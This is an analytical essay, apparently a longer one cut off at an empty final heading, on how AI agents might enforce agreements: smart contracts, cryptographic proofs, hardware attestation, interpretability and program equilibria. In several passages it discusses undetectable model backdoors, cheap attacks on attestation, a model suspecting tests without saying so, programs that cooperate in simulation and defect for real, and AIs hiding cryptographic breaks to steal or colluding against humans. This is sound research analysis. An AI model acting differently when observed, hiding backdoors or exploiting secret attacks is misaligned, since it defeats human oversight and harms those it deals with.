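Researchers have begun to use games to test whether AI agents would make good use of a reliable contract. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of language models play on a four-by-four board. Both players start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one. Entering a red square uses up a red chip, and entering a blue square uses up a blue one. One player starts with 14 chips, all red, and the other with 14, all blue. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and one who doesn't scores nothing.

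The players can promise to pay for each other's later moves. Nothing in the basic game enforces these promises, so a player can break a promise once it has what it needs. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to honour 1 percent of its promises, and Qwen-3-30B 94 percent.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, an AI judge turned the agreed terms into short code listing who would pay for which squares. Once both players accepted the code, the chips moved automatically, and a player that ran out of the chips it owed scored zero. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the next move.

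Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. Neither player needed help on 20 boards, each needed chips from the other on 20, and only one needed help on 40. When the players needed each other's chips, both finished in 79 percent of games with coded contracts, 61 percent with no contract, and 46 percent with contracts in ordinary language.

Surprisingly, an enforced contract could do worse than none. The judge's errors don't explain this, since it made only three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved. Contracts in either form covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the two players needed four between them, so they had to trade for the rest. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed less than half as many trades. When they declined to trade, they usually gave the contract as their reason, even though it didn't cover enough squares to get them to the goal.

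On the boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. This offers limited reassurance to anyone who expects to be the weaker party, because the gain may simply reflect poor bargaining by the stronger players. Wyse and colleagues suggest that these players failed to spot contracts that would have served them better and fell back on even splits. In about half of the contracts on these boards, each player agreed to pay for the same number of squares, although one of them could have reached the goal alone.

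Another type of contract, in which the players traded shares of their final score, was easier to exploit. On the same boards, 39 percent of these contracts gave points to only one player. When GPT-4.1 was shown during the negotiation how much the other player depended on it, the stronger side secured a net 12.9 points on average, compared with 5.1 when it wasn't. More capable AIs would presumably spot such an advantage more often.

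### Contracts compared with other ways to cooperate

Methods other than contracts can also get selfish agents to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four methods in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which three players decide whether to contribute to a shared fund. They used six language models, counting one that played both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and told each to maximise its own points. Every model played every other, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions.

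- With repetition, the same players meet again and again and remember what happened in the last three rounds. After each round there is an 80 percent chance of another.
- With reputation, players change partners every round but can see how a new partner has behaved before. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- With a mediator, players can hand their decision to a third party whose plan they all know. It might cooperate on their behalf if everyone has handed over the decision, and defect if anyone hasn't.
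- With a contract, players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A small contract solves the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that the researchers used. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 2. A lone defector then gets 1 and its victim gets 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each gets 1. Each player therefore gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

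The models had to invent these contracts. Each model proposed one, the players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if the players accepted it. The players chose a mediator's plan by a similar vote. The researchers scored the results on a scale from 0 percent, where everyone defected, to 100 percent, where everyone cooperated. They also simulated users repeatedly switching to whichever models earned the most, though they could not do this for reputation.

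| Method | Average score | Score after users switch to the best models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, simple version | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts did best at first, but their lead over mediators and repetition almost vanished once the less successful models had dropped out. The result for repetition is the most striking, because repetition needs no code or enforcer. AIs that expected to deal with one another for a long time might keep many of their agreements without smart contracts or courts. Repetition protects much less against a robbery that leaves the victim permanently unable to retaliate.

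Tewolde and colleagues proved that, if future rounds are likely enough, full cooperation can be stable under any of the methods except the simple version of reputation, for which they proved a slightly weaker result. So the poor scores for reputation reflect how these models behaved. They even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. This counts slightly against the property-security argument, which relies on B drawing conclusions about A from how A treats H. But these were mostly small or older models playing for points, and AIs with real property at stake might look more closely at each other's records.

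Both experiments had perfect enforcement built in. The software that ran the games had a complete and accurate record of what every player had done, made every payment that a contract required, and could not be bribed or attacked. No player could seize another's chips or reject the final score. The results are evidence that language models will often agree to a contract and benefit from it when a perfect enforcer already exists. The experiments did not test whether AIs could build such an enforcer, or whether it would survive an attempt by the strongest AI to escape its control.

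The games also left out anyone who was not playing. If A and B signed a contract to rob H and share the proceeds, and both kept to it, they would score as cooperating successfully. Tewolde and colleagues themselves warn that agents who cooperate with one another may do so at everyone else's expense.

### Agents with money

The agents in all these tests used simulated funds, but the design of a blockchain does not prevent an AI from holding real ones. The network checks whether a signature is valid, not whether a human produced it. An AI agent with a private key can receive money, lock it in a contract and pay other agents.

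Companies are preparing for agents to do this on a larger scale. OpenAI's test, introduced in February 2026, included contracts from Tempo, a blockchain designed for many cheap payments in stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. OpenAI said it expected such payments by AI agents to grow, but it gave no figures for how much agents already held or paid one another. This is therefore evidence of what developers expect, not of an existing economy in which AIs own things.

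Holding a key also doesn't mean owning what it controls. Wyse and colleagues describe today's agents as acting on behalf of people and organisations, so an agent that pays for computing time would normally be spending its user's money. Whoever runs an agent's computer can generally copy the agent's key or switch the agent off. For a smart contract to protect an AI's own property, the AI would need a way to keep its key from the people who run its hardware.

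### Anyone with a key can take part

The fourth premise of the substitution argument, that humans are not parties to the device that AIs use, is false for an open blockchain. If H holds 10 units on the same ledger as A and B, the network will reject any transfer of those units without a signature from H's key, however powerful A and B are. H can also lock money in escrow and demand a deposit from A that H collects automatically if A fails to deliver.

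H would still be at a disadvantage. A could probably find flaws that H had missed in a contract, or trick H into signing a bad one. A could also threaten H until H gave up the key. But a less capable AI would face much the same dangers. H could reduce some of them by hiring an AI to check the code or by sticking to simple contracts that many others had used safely.

A and B could shut H out only by deliberate action. They could set up a private ledger that accepted only keys they approved. Or, if they controlled most of the computers running the open ledger, they could change its rules and assign H's units to themselves. Every other holder would then know that A and B could do the same to them.

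An open ledger therefore resembles general law in that its rules are public, a large group enforces them together, and they protect weak and strong holders alike. AIs that kept their savings on it would have some reason to leave H's entry alone, much the same reason Assadi gives for leaving human property alone in general. But that would protect only what H kept on the ledger, and A could still take H's house.

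## Cryptographic proof of what an agent is and will do

A deposit on a ledger won't protect B's factories if A thinks the factories are worth more than the deposit. B would therefore like assurance about what A is and what it will do. Writers on cooperation between AIs often expect verifiable commitments to provide this, meaning commitments whose content or execution others can check by cryptography, certified hardware or inspection. But these writers tend to confuse four different claims that A might want to prove.

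| What A wants to prove | Method | Cost in late 2026 | What B must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed a message earlier | Hash commitment | Almost nothing | The hash function |
| A particular model produced an output | Zero-knowledge proof | About 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model | The cryptography and the proof software |
| A particular program is running on a machine | Hardware attestation | A few percent | The chip's maker and anyone who can open the machine |
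| A model will keep its word in every case | None that works for large neural networks | – | – |

### Fixing a message in advance

In Dai's example, two countries avoid a war by rolling a ten-sided die. A and B could roll one over a network, without a referee, using a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from its fingerprint or find a second text with the same fingerprint.

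1. A picks a digit from 0 to 9, adds its own name and a long random string, and publishes the hash of all three together. B does the same.
2. Once both hashes are public, A and B reveal what they hashed. Each recomputes the other's hash to check that nothing has changed. They add the two digits, and the last digit of the sum is the result.

If A picked 7 and B picked 8, the sum is 15 and the die shows 5. The result is random as long as either of them picked at random. Without the long string, B could hash each of the ten digits and see which one matched A's fingerprint.

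This requires almost no resources, but it only stops A from changing what it said. If A sees it is about to lose, it can refuse to reveal its digit, although it could be made to forfeit a deposit held in escrow for doing so. A can also start the war even after losing the roll.

### Proving which model gave an answer

If B has dealt with one model a thousand times and it has always kept its word, B would want to know that the same model is answering today. Ordinary users already have this problem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a routing service could secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could alter the reply, and that the quality of the reply is an unreliable guide to whether either has happened.

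A zero-knowledge proof lets agent A show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private numbers that went into it. Here those numbers are the model's weights, which are set in training and largely determine how it responds.

1. A publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like the fingerprint of the die roll.
2. A runs the model and encodes every step of the arithmetic as a polynomial. One false step changes the polynomial's value almost everywhere.
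3. A commits to the polynomial and then has to show that it is correct at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If each point comes at random from a set of 10¹⁸, a false record passes a single check with a chance of at most one in a trillion.
4. A calculates the random points from a hash of its own commitment. It can't know them before it has fixed the polynomial, so B doesn't have to be there to choose them.

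Until recently, such proofs were too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 44 minutes to prove each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, describes a prototype that proves about 110 tokens a second on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The model it was used with has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for any one token. The hardware and workloads differ too much for a fair ratio, but the newer system is clearly far faster.

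FlashProve still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model. It also handles at most 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). An AI deciding whether to go to war would presumably use more than that in its reasoning.

Spot checks take less computation than full proofs. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks only a path through the network's calculations, and committing to those calculations takes 5.8 milliseconds. An older full proof for a model with 7 billion weights took 388 seconds. B could also ask A to publish a hash of every reply, then choose one in a thousand at random and demand full proofs of those. This would add 7 to 9 percent to A's costs. B would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 false replies, but only a 0.1 percent chance of catching a single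 false reply, which might be all A needed to take everything B owns.

B has to trust the software as well as the mathematics. FlashProve exists as a paper, as a protocol in the proof language Lean, and as the code that runs. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise the three match, so a person has to read the Lean statements and check.

Even a perfect proof covers only the outputs that A chooses to prove. A could use a model that B trusts to negotiate, and use another model somewhere else to plan the robbery.

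### Proving what a machine is running

Hardware attestation takes much less computation. A company such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia puts a secret signing key in each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When A starts a program in the chip's protected mode, the chip computes a hash of the program. B sends a fresh random number, so that A can't reuse an old signature, and the chip signs the number and the hash together. B checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hash with the hash of the program A promised to run.

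The protected mode slows most queries to language models by less than 7 percent, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024). But B has to trust the manufacturer not to certify false keys, and has to trust anyone who can open the machine. The protection that Nvidia declares for the H100 does not extend to sophisticated physical attacks, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out. That gap may be acceptable to someone renting a computer from a reputable company, but it is much worse for B, because A would be vouching for its own machines and could take them apart whenever it liked.

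Physical attacks have also become cheap. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester et al., 2025) describes a device costing about $50 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and defeats the protected modes of Intel and AMD chips. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the encrypted traffic between a processor and a newer kind of memory. Because the encryption always turned the same data into the same scrambled text, they could work out the secret signing keys. They could then forge attestations that passed as genuine, and even make an AI program appear to be running under Nvidia's protection when it was not.

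Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. StackWarp, which researchers at the CISPA security centre in Germany published in January 2026, let whoever ran an AMD server tamper with a protected program using only software. AMD could fix that with a patch. Physical attacks are harder to fix, and chip makers generally don't promise to prevent them.

A and B could keep the machine in a room that both of them guard, or leave it with a third party. But as with the strongroom, somebody would have to stop A from breaking in. Attesting one machine also provides no evidence about A's other machines.

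### Why knowing the weights is not enough

Even if all of these tools worked perfectly and B knew exactly which weights A was running, B still would not know what A was going to do.

A short program, such as a 20-line escrow contract, may have few enough cases that someone can prove what happens in all of them. A large neural network is harder to check because it consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote or labelled with a purpose. Another agent can't test every input either, because a model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has more than 10⁵⁴⁰⁰ possible requests of 1,024 tokens.

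B could settle for running a copy of A through 1,000 randomly chosen situations. If the copy never stole, B could be 95 percent confident that A would steal in fewer than about 0.3 percent of such situations. That is good enough for a lot of ordinary trade, but much less useful against a robbery that would be profitable only in a rare situation the sample missed. A might also realise that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

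It is also difficult to state the promise precisely enough to prove. "A will never transfer more than 10 units without B's signature" has an exact meaning, but to prove "A will not take B's property," somebody would first have to define taking for factories, ideas, orbits and everything else B might own.

A and B can partly avoid both difficulties by putting a small program between A's network and the outside world. If every payment A makes has to pass through a program that blocks transfers above 10 units, B needs a proof only about that program, whatever the network's goals. This works as long as the program is A's only way to act. That would be a reasonable arrangement for A's bank account. It would fail for A's armies unless the same kind of program controlled every weapon A had.

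### Backdoors that an inspector cannot find

Large networks are hard to inspect, and someone who builds one can also deliberately hide behaviour in it that no feasible inspection will reveal. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that such hiding is possible for certain models that sort inputs into classes, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

Suppose a bank pays a contractor to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The contractor trains an honest model, then adds a hidden rule that approves any application in which certain small details form a valid digital signature on the rest. Only the contractor has the key that makes such signatures, so only the contractor can tell an applicant how to change those details. The bank could test the model for a century without finding an application on which it differed from the honest one.

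This method works for any model, but it hides the backdoor only from someone who can submit inputs and see the answers. An inspector who could read the code might spot the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues gave another construction that hides the backdoor even under full inspection. It applies to networks that first mix their inputs using random numbers and then learn only how to weigh the results. The contractor draws the numbers from a special pattern that looks random to anyone without the key, so seeing all the weights and the training data doesn't help the inspector. The contractor can plant the backdoor even while following an agreed training procedure on agreed data, as long as it chooses the random numbers.

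Both theorems assume that the inspector has limited computing power. The signature version also requires signatures that nobody can forge. The version that survives full inspection requires certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, to be hard to solve. It also covers only simple kinds of network, which are very different from those used in current AI models.

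Later research has helped both attackers and inspectors. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Even someone with full access to the weights couldn't trigger the backdoor without the key. This is a weaker property than being undetectable, since an inspector might notice a strange circuit and refuse to deal with its owner. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that this kind of protection does not extend to backdoors that an attacker plants by corrupting the training data.

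Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, showed in *Oblivious defense in ML models* (2025) that users can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function *f*, and a user wants *f*(*x*) but fears that *x* contains a trigger. The user can pick a random *r*, ask the model for *f*(*x* + *r*) and *f*(*r*), and subtract the second answer from the first. The model never sees *x*, so the trigger has no effect. The method only works when the correct answers have a simple mathematical structure like this, and decisions such as whether A should honour a treaty with B do not.

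A more promising remedy for B is to produce the random numbers for training jointly with A, by the same method as the die roll, so that A can't draw them from a special pattern. A would also have to prove that it trained on those numbers and on the agreed data. Researchers are working on proofs about training. One system, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), took 41 to 59 seconds to prove a 512-token check on models with 1 to 2 billion weights. But this could help only with models that A and B train from now on, such as a successor they build together, and not with A itself, which is already trained.

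### Whether AIs could read each other's minds

Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that AIs could inspect each other's minds. Assadi objected that neural networks are "opaque even to themselves", more like brains than software that anyone could formally verify. Assadi also doubts that sharing weights would give AIs much of an advantage over humans, since people can scan human brains too. I don't think the comparison with brain scans holds up, because nobody can run a scan through a thousand situations, but the objection about opacity is harder to dismiss.

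Research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, gives Assadi some support. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explains that Anthropic's team turned away from trying to fully understand how networks work because this had proved difficult and the company needed tools that could improve safety within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Models have also become harder to follow from outside. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

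But researchers can now translate some of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe that activity and another to reconstruct it from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have captured much of the activity. Using this method, they found that Claude Opus 4.6 had unspoken suspicions of being tested. Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its models, although Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

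Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, arguing that networks were never as tangled as most researchers believed. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, and estimated that about 90 percent of its neurons' signals have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but noted that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

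Assadi's phrase now looks too strong, but B would need more than a mostly legible A. In a network with a million neurons, 2 percent is 20,000 neurons that nobody can explain, which is more than enough to hide a plan. B could also know what each part does without knowing what the parts will do together. And most of the models in this research did not arrange their own weights to get past an inspector, as A might. Superhuman AIs would surely be better inspectors than today's researchers, but they would also be better at hiding things, and I know of no argument that settles which skill would improve faster.

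### What it would cost to become legible

If existing minds stay too hard to read, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that AIs redesign themselves. B could then refuse to deal with any AI that contained a part B couldn't explain, so it wouldn't have to understand every possible mind.

Cammarata's results suggest that making a network legible might sacrifice less performance than expected. In InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense to researchers. Cammarata retrained it with design changes that other engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn. With the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of those neurons became easy to interpret. In this case, the network became more legible and also learned better. It would be rash to assume the same of an AI that can plan a war, but there is now less support for the common belief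 that legible networks must perform much worse.

The larger harm from disclosure may come in bargaining. In the earlier example of a disputed estate worth 100, each party could expect 40 by fighting. If B can read A's mind, it learns that A would accept anything above 40, so it can offer 41 and keep 59 instead of the 50 it would get from an even split. A would presumably demand to read B's mind in return. If A handed over its weights, B could also copy A and search the copies for inputs that trick it.

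Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle let an agent prove one fact about its weights while keeping the rest secret. But they only work for facts that a calculation can check, and no calculation can yet check whether an agent intends to keep an agreement.

### If one AI can break another's cryptography

Hash commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and attestation all depend on problems that are supposed to be too hard for anyone to solve. Until 2026, decades of failed attempts by human mathematicians gave B some reason to trust that they were. AIs have begun to find attacks that those mathematicians missed. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discusses two from July, both found by a Claude Mythos model that Anthropic had not released. One was on the signature scheme HAWK and the other on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES.

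On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which engineers are adopting because it should resist quantum computers. The main result is a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, which are efficient to use because of their regular pattern. Ignoring constants, the number of steps in the attack grows like *n* raised to the power log *n*, where *n* is the size of the lattice's building blocks. With logarithms to base 2, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. By comparison, an attack that took 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

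The constants protect today's systems. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), an expert panel estimated them and found that, against the weakest settings of the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack gains its advantage only when the building blocks are extremely large, whereas the standards use fixed sizes of 1,024 or less. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the only public statement from NIST (2026), the agency behind those standards, names no algorithms and gives no technical details. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon. It also found that Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for unstructured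 lattices. That is reassuring for people who use them to keep secrets, but it also makes backdoors hidden with them look more secure.

A separate announcement two days later is more worrying. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that AI companies had privately told the US government about discoveries affecting cryptography already in use. Officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but didn't name the affected systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the accompanying advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many current signatures depend on, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, is more cautious because the National Security Agency usually approves only one method of each type, so leaving a method off its list doesn't imply it is unsafe.

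If Valsorda is right, this could matter a great deal for smart contracts. Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts both rely on a 256-bit elliptic curve. That curve is not one of those Valsorda names, and nobody has said publicly whether the discoveries apply to it. An AI that could break it could sign for any account whose public key was visible, and a smart contract working as designed would accept the signature and release the assets.

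The discoverers in this case reported what they had found, but A would have good reason to keep such an attack secret. If A could forge B's signature, it could empty B's account and leave everyone thinking B had been careless with its key. B would see the same valid signatures and proofs whether or not A had such an attack. B's security would depend on its guess about how far A's research had got, which is much the same private information that makes bargaining difficult without cryptography.

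As precautions, CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them, and building systems whose parts are quick to replace. FlashProve relies on hash functions, which Anthropic expects to withstand quantum computers. A theft that became public could also destroy the value of the ledger on which A kept its own savings. But B has to replace a broken scheme before an attacker exploits it, and B may not know that it is broken. Soghoian describes how, even after a responsible disclosure, the public had only hints to work from, while the experts who knew the details were apparently sworn to secrecy.

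The least capable AIs would be the most exposed, because they would be the last to learn that a scheme had failed. They would have some reason to prefer protection that didn't depend on winning a race against A, much as H would.

### Cheap checks for weak parties

Cryptography also lets weak parties check the work of stronger ones, which they can rarely do elsewhere. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to check the answer. Proofs of computation have the same imbalance on a much larger scale. FlashProve needs an H100 GPU and about 290 gigabytes of memory to produce a proof. Checking one for a 1,024-token request takes a download of roughly 19 megabytes and about 21 seconds on a single thread of an ordinary processor.

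H could therefore check a proof from A even if H were far less capable than A. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that humans can't join agreements among superintelligences because they can't reason reliably about the code. If A can prove that its code has some property, H can check the proof without reading the code, just as someone can check the factors of 8,051 without knowing how they were found.

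H has to understand what A has proved. Suppose A and B offer a proof that the machines enforcing their treaty will never move a party's property without that party's key. H checks the proof, and it passes. But the treaty defines "party" as A or B, so the proof is valid and still doesn't protect H's 10 units.

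## Agreements between agents that read each other's code

Suppose A and B could each confirm exactly which program the other was running. Each could then write a program that cooperates only with programs that would cooperate in return. Game theorists have proved that this can make cooperation stable in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, without a deposit, a court or any prospect of meeting again.

### Choosing programs instead of moves

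In the ordinary game, A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are the same as before: each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. In a program game, A and B each submit a program instead. Each program receives the other's code as input and then cooperates or defects on its owner's behalf.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium". It describes a set of programs, one per player, that read one another's code. The set is in equilibrium if no player would gain by switching only its own program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) cites earlier versions of the idea from 1984 and 1988.

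Defecting is always better in the ordinary game because B's move stays the same whatever A does. But in a program game, if A switches to a program that defects, B's program can read the new code and defect too, so A may get 0 instead of 3.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest program that uses this, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code matches its own character for character and defects otherwise. If A and B both hand in CliqueBot, each gets 2. If B hands in anything else, A's CliqueBot defects, and B gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

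Cooperating only when the two programs match exactly is also very fragile. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AIs at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that an extra space is enough to break it. Or agent A might write "if the programs match, cooperate, otherwise defect" while agent B writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the programs would defect against each other because their text differs.

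Looser comparisons are easy to fool. Filan once entered a tournament in which many programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a string that seemed to promise cooperation. In an earlier tournament, as Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained the words that other programs looked for and defected anyway.

A and B could agree on the exact code beforehand. That seems feasible for two AIs writing a treaty, but much less so for thousands of AIs that different companies built at different times.

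### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that respond to what the other program will do, regardless of how its owner wrote it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC searches all possible proofs up to a set length and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects.

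DUPOC never gets −1, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will, and a sound proof system proves only true statements. For the same reason, no program can get 3 against it.

When two DUPOCs meet, they cooperate, as long as they search proofs of sufficient length. This is hard to see because A's program cooperates only if it can prove that B's will, and B's only if it can prove that A's will, so it looks as though both searches must fail and both programs must defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, some 95 percent said that both would defect.

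The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that, for any statement S, if a proof system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", then it can prove S. Here S is "both programs cooperate". If S has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. This meets the theorem's condition, so S does have a proof.

Löb's argument works by way of a sentence that refers to itself.

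1. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.
2. Suppose S has a proof. Anyone can check that proof, so there is also a proof that S has a proof. Together, the two give a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. The programs find that proof and cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate.
4. This is exactly what S says, so steps 2 and 3 amount to a proof of S.
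5. Since S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof. Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works for programs that only search for proofs up to a certain length, even if A's limit is lower than B's.

Critch and colleagues also considered CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds more trusting than DUPOC. The reasoning is the same as for DUPOC, with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so it does not depend on cooperation being good for the players.

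*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect and CUPOD must cooperate, which gives DUPOC 3 and CUPOD −1.

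Duclaux and colleagues checked their proofs by computer and found that Critch and colleagues had misjudged another program. This program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect". Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but it defects against everyone. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. If the program defects, "I cooperate" is false, so the statement it was trying to prove is true, and Löb's theorem guarantees that it finds the proof. An agent could evidently submit a five-line program and be wrong about what it would do.

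Searching through all proofs in alphabetical order would take far too long, but Critch and colleagues point out that two DUPOCs could try the known proof of their own cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second.

Large neural networks are a more serious obstacle, because it is very hard to prove anything about them. DUPOC defects against any program it can't analyse, even one that would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues designed a version that cooperates with probability *q* if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with at least probability *q*. With *q* at 0.9, two such programs both cooperate at least 80 percent of the time. This version allows for some randomness in the other program's behaviour, but B would still need a proof about A's network.

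### Cooperating after a simulation

B's program could instead run A's program and copy what it does. This works even if A's program is a network that nobody understands. But if A's program does the same, each program keeps running the other and neither ever finishes.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple solution. With a small probability *e*, the program cooperates without simulating the other. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each layer of simulation has a chance *e* of being the last. Eventually one simulated program cooperates without running another simulation, and the program in each layer above copies that move. Oesterheld compares this with tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

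Suppose B hands in this program and A hands in one that always defects. With probability *e*, B's program cooperates and A gets 3. The rest of the time, B's program simulates A's, which defects, so B's program defects too and A gets 0. A therefore earns 3*e* on average, compared with 2 for cooperating. A program that cooperates only some of the time earns something in between. Cooperation is therefore stable as long as 3*e* is at most 2, so *e* can be at most two thirds.

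| *e* | What always defecting earns | What the simulating program loses to a defector | Average number of simulations when two copies meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

A lower *e* gives better protection but takes more computation. Running a large AI ninety-nine times would take a great deal of computation, though Oesterheld told Filan that a program could sometimes recognise what the simulations would lead to and skip them.

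A and B wouldn't have to choose the same method. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that a simulating program and a proof-seeking one cooperate with each other, and that this is an equilibrium too. The result is easiest to see when the proof-seeking program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will". The proof is short because the simulating program copies the action its simulation produces.

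With three players, the number of simulations can grow exponentially. Each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 2 − 2*e* new ones on average. If *e* is 0.1, that is 1.8, which makes about 357 simulations in the tenth layer alone. Cooper and colleagues solved this problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how many layers there will be. A and B could produce such a sequence with a third AI much as they would roll a die over a network.

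It can also be hard to tell which AI is to blame for a defection. Suppose a third AI, C, wants to punish whichever of A and B defects first. It simulates A and sees A defect, but A may only have been retaliating after simulating B. Cooper and colleagues' programs can look back through several layers of simulation to see who defected first. Cooper and colleagues also proved that, without shared random numbers, no simulating program can achieve everything that exact-copy programs can.

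All of this assumes that a program can't tell a simulation from the real game. If A's program could, it would cooperate in every simulation, defect in the real game, and get 3 each time. This may be hard to prevent with very capable AIs, since even Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested.

### Programs that cooperate whatever happens

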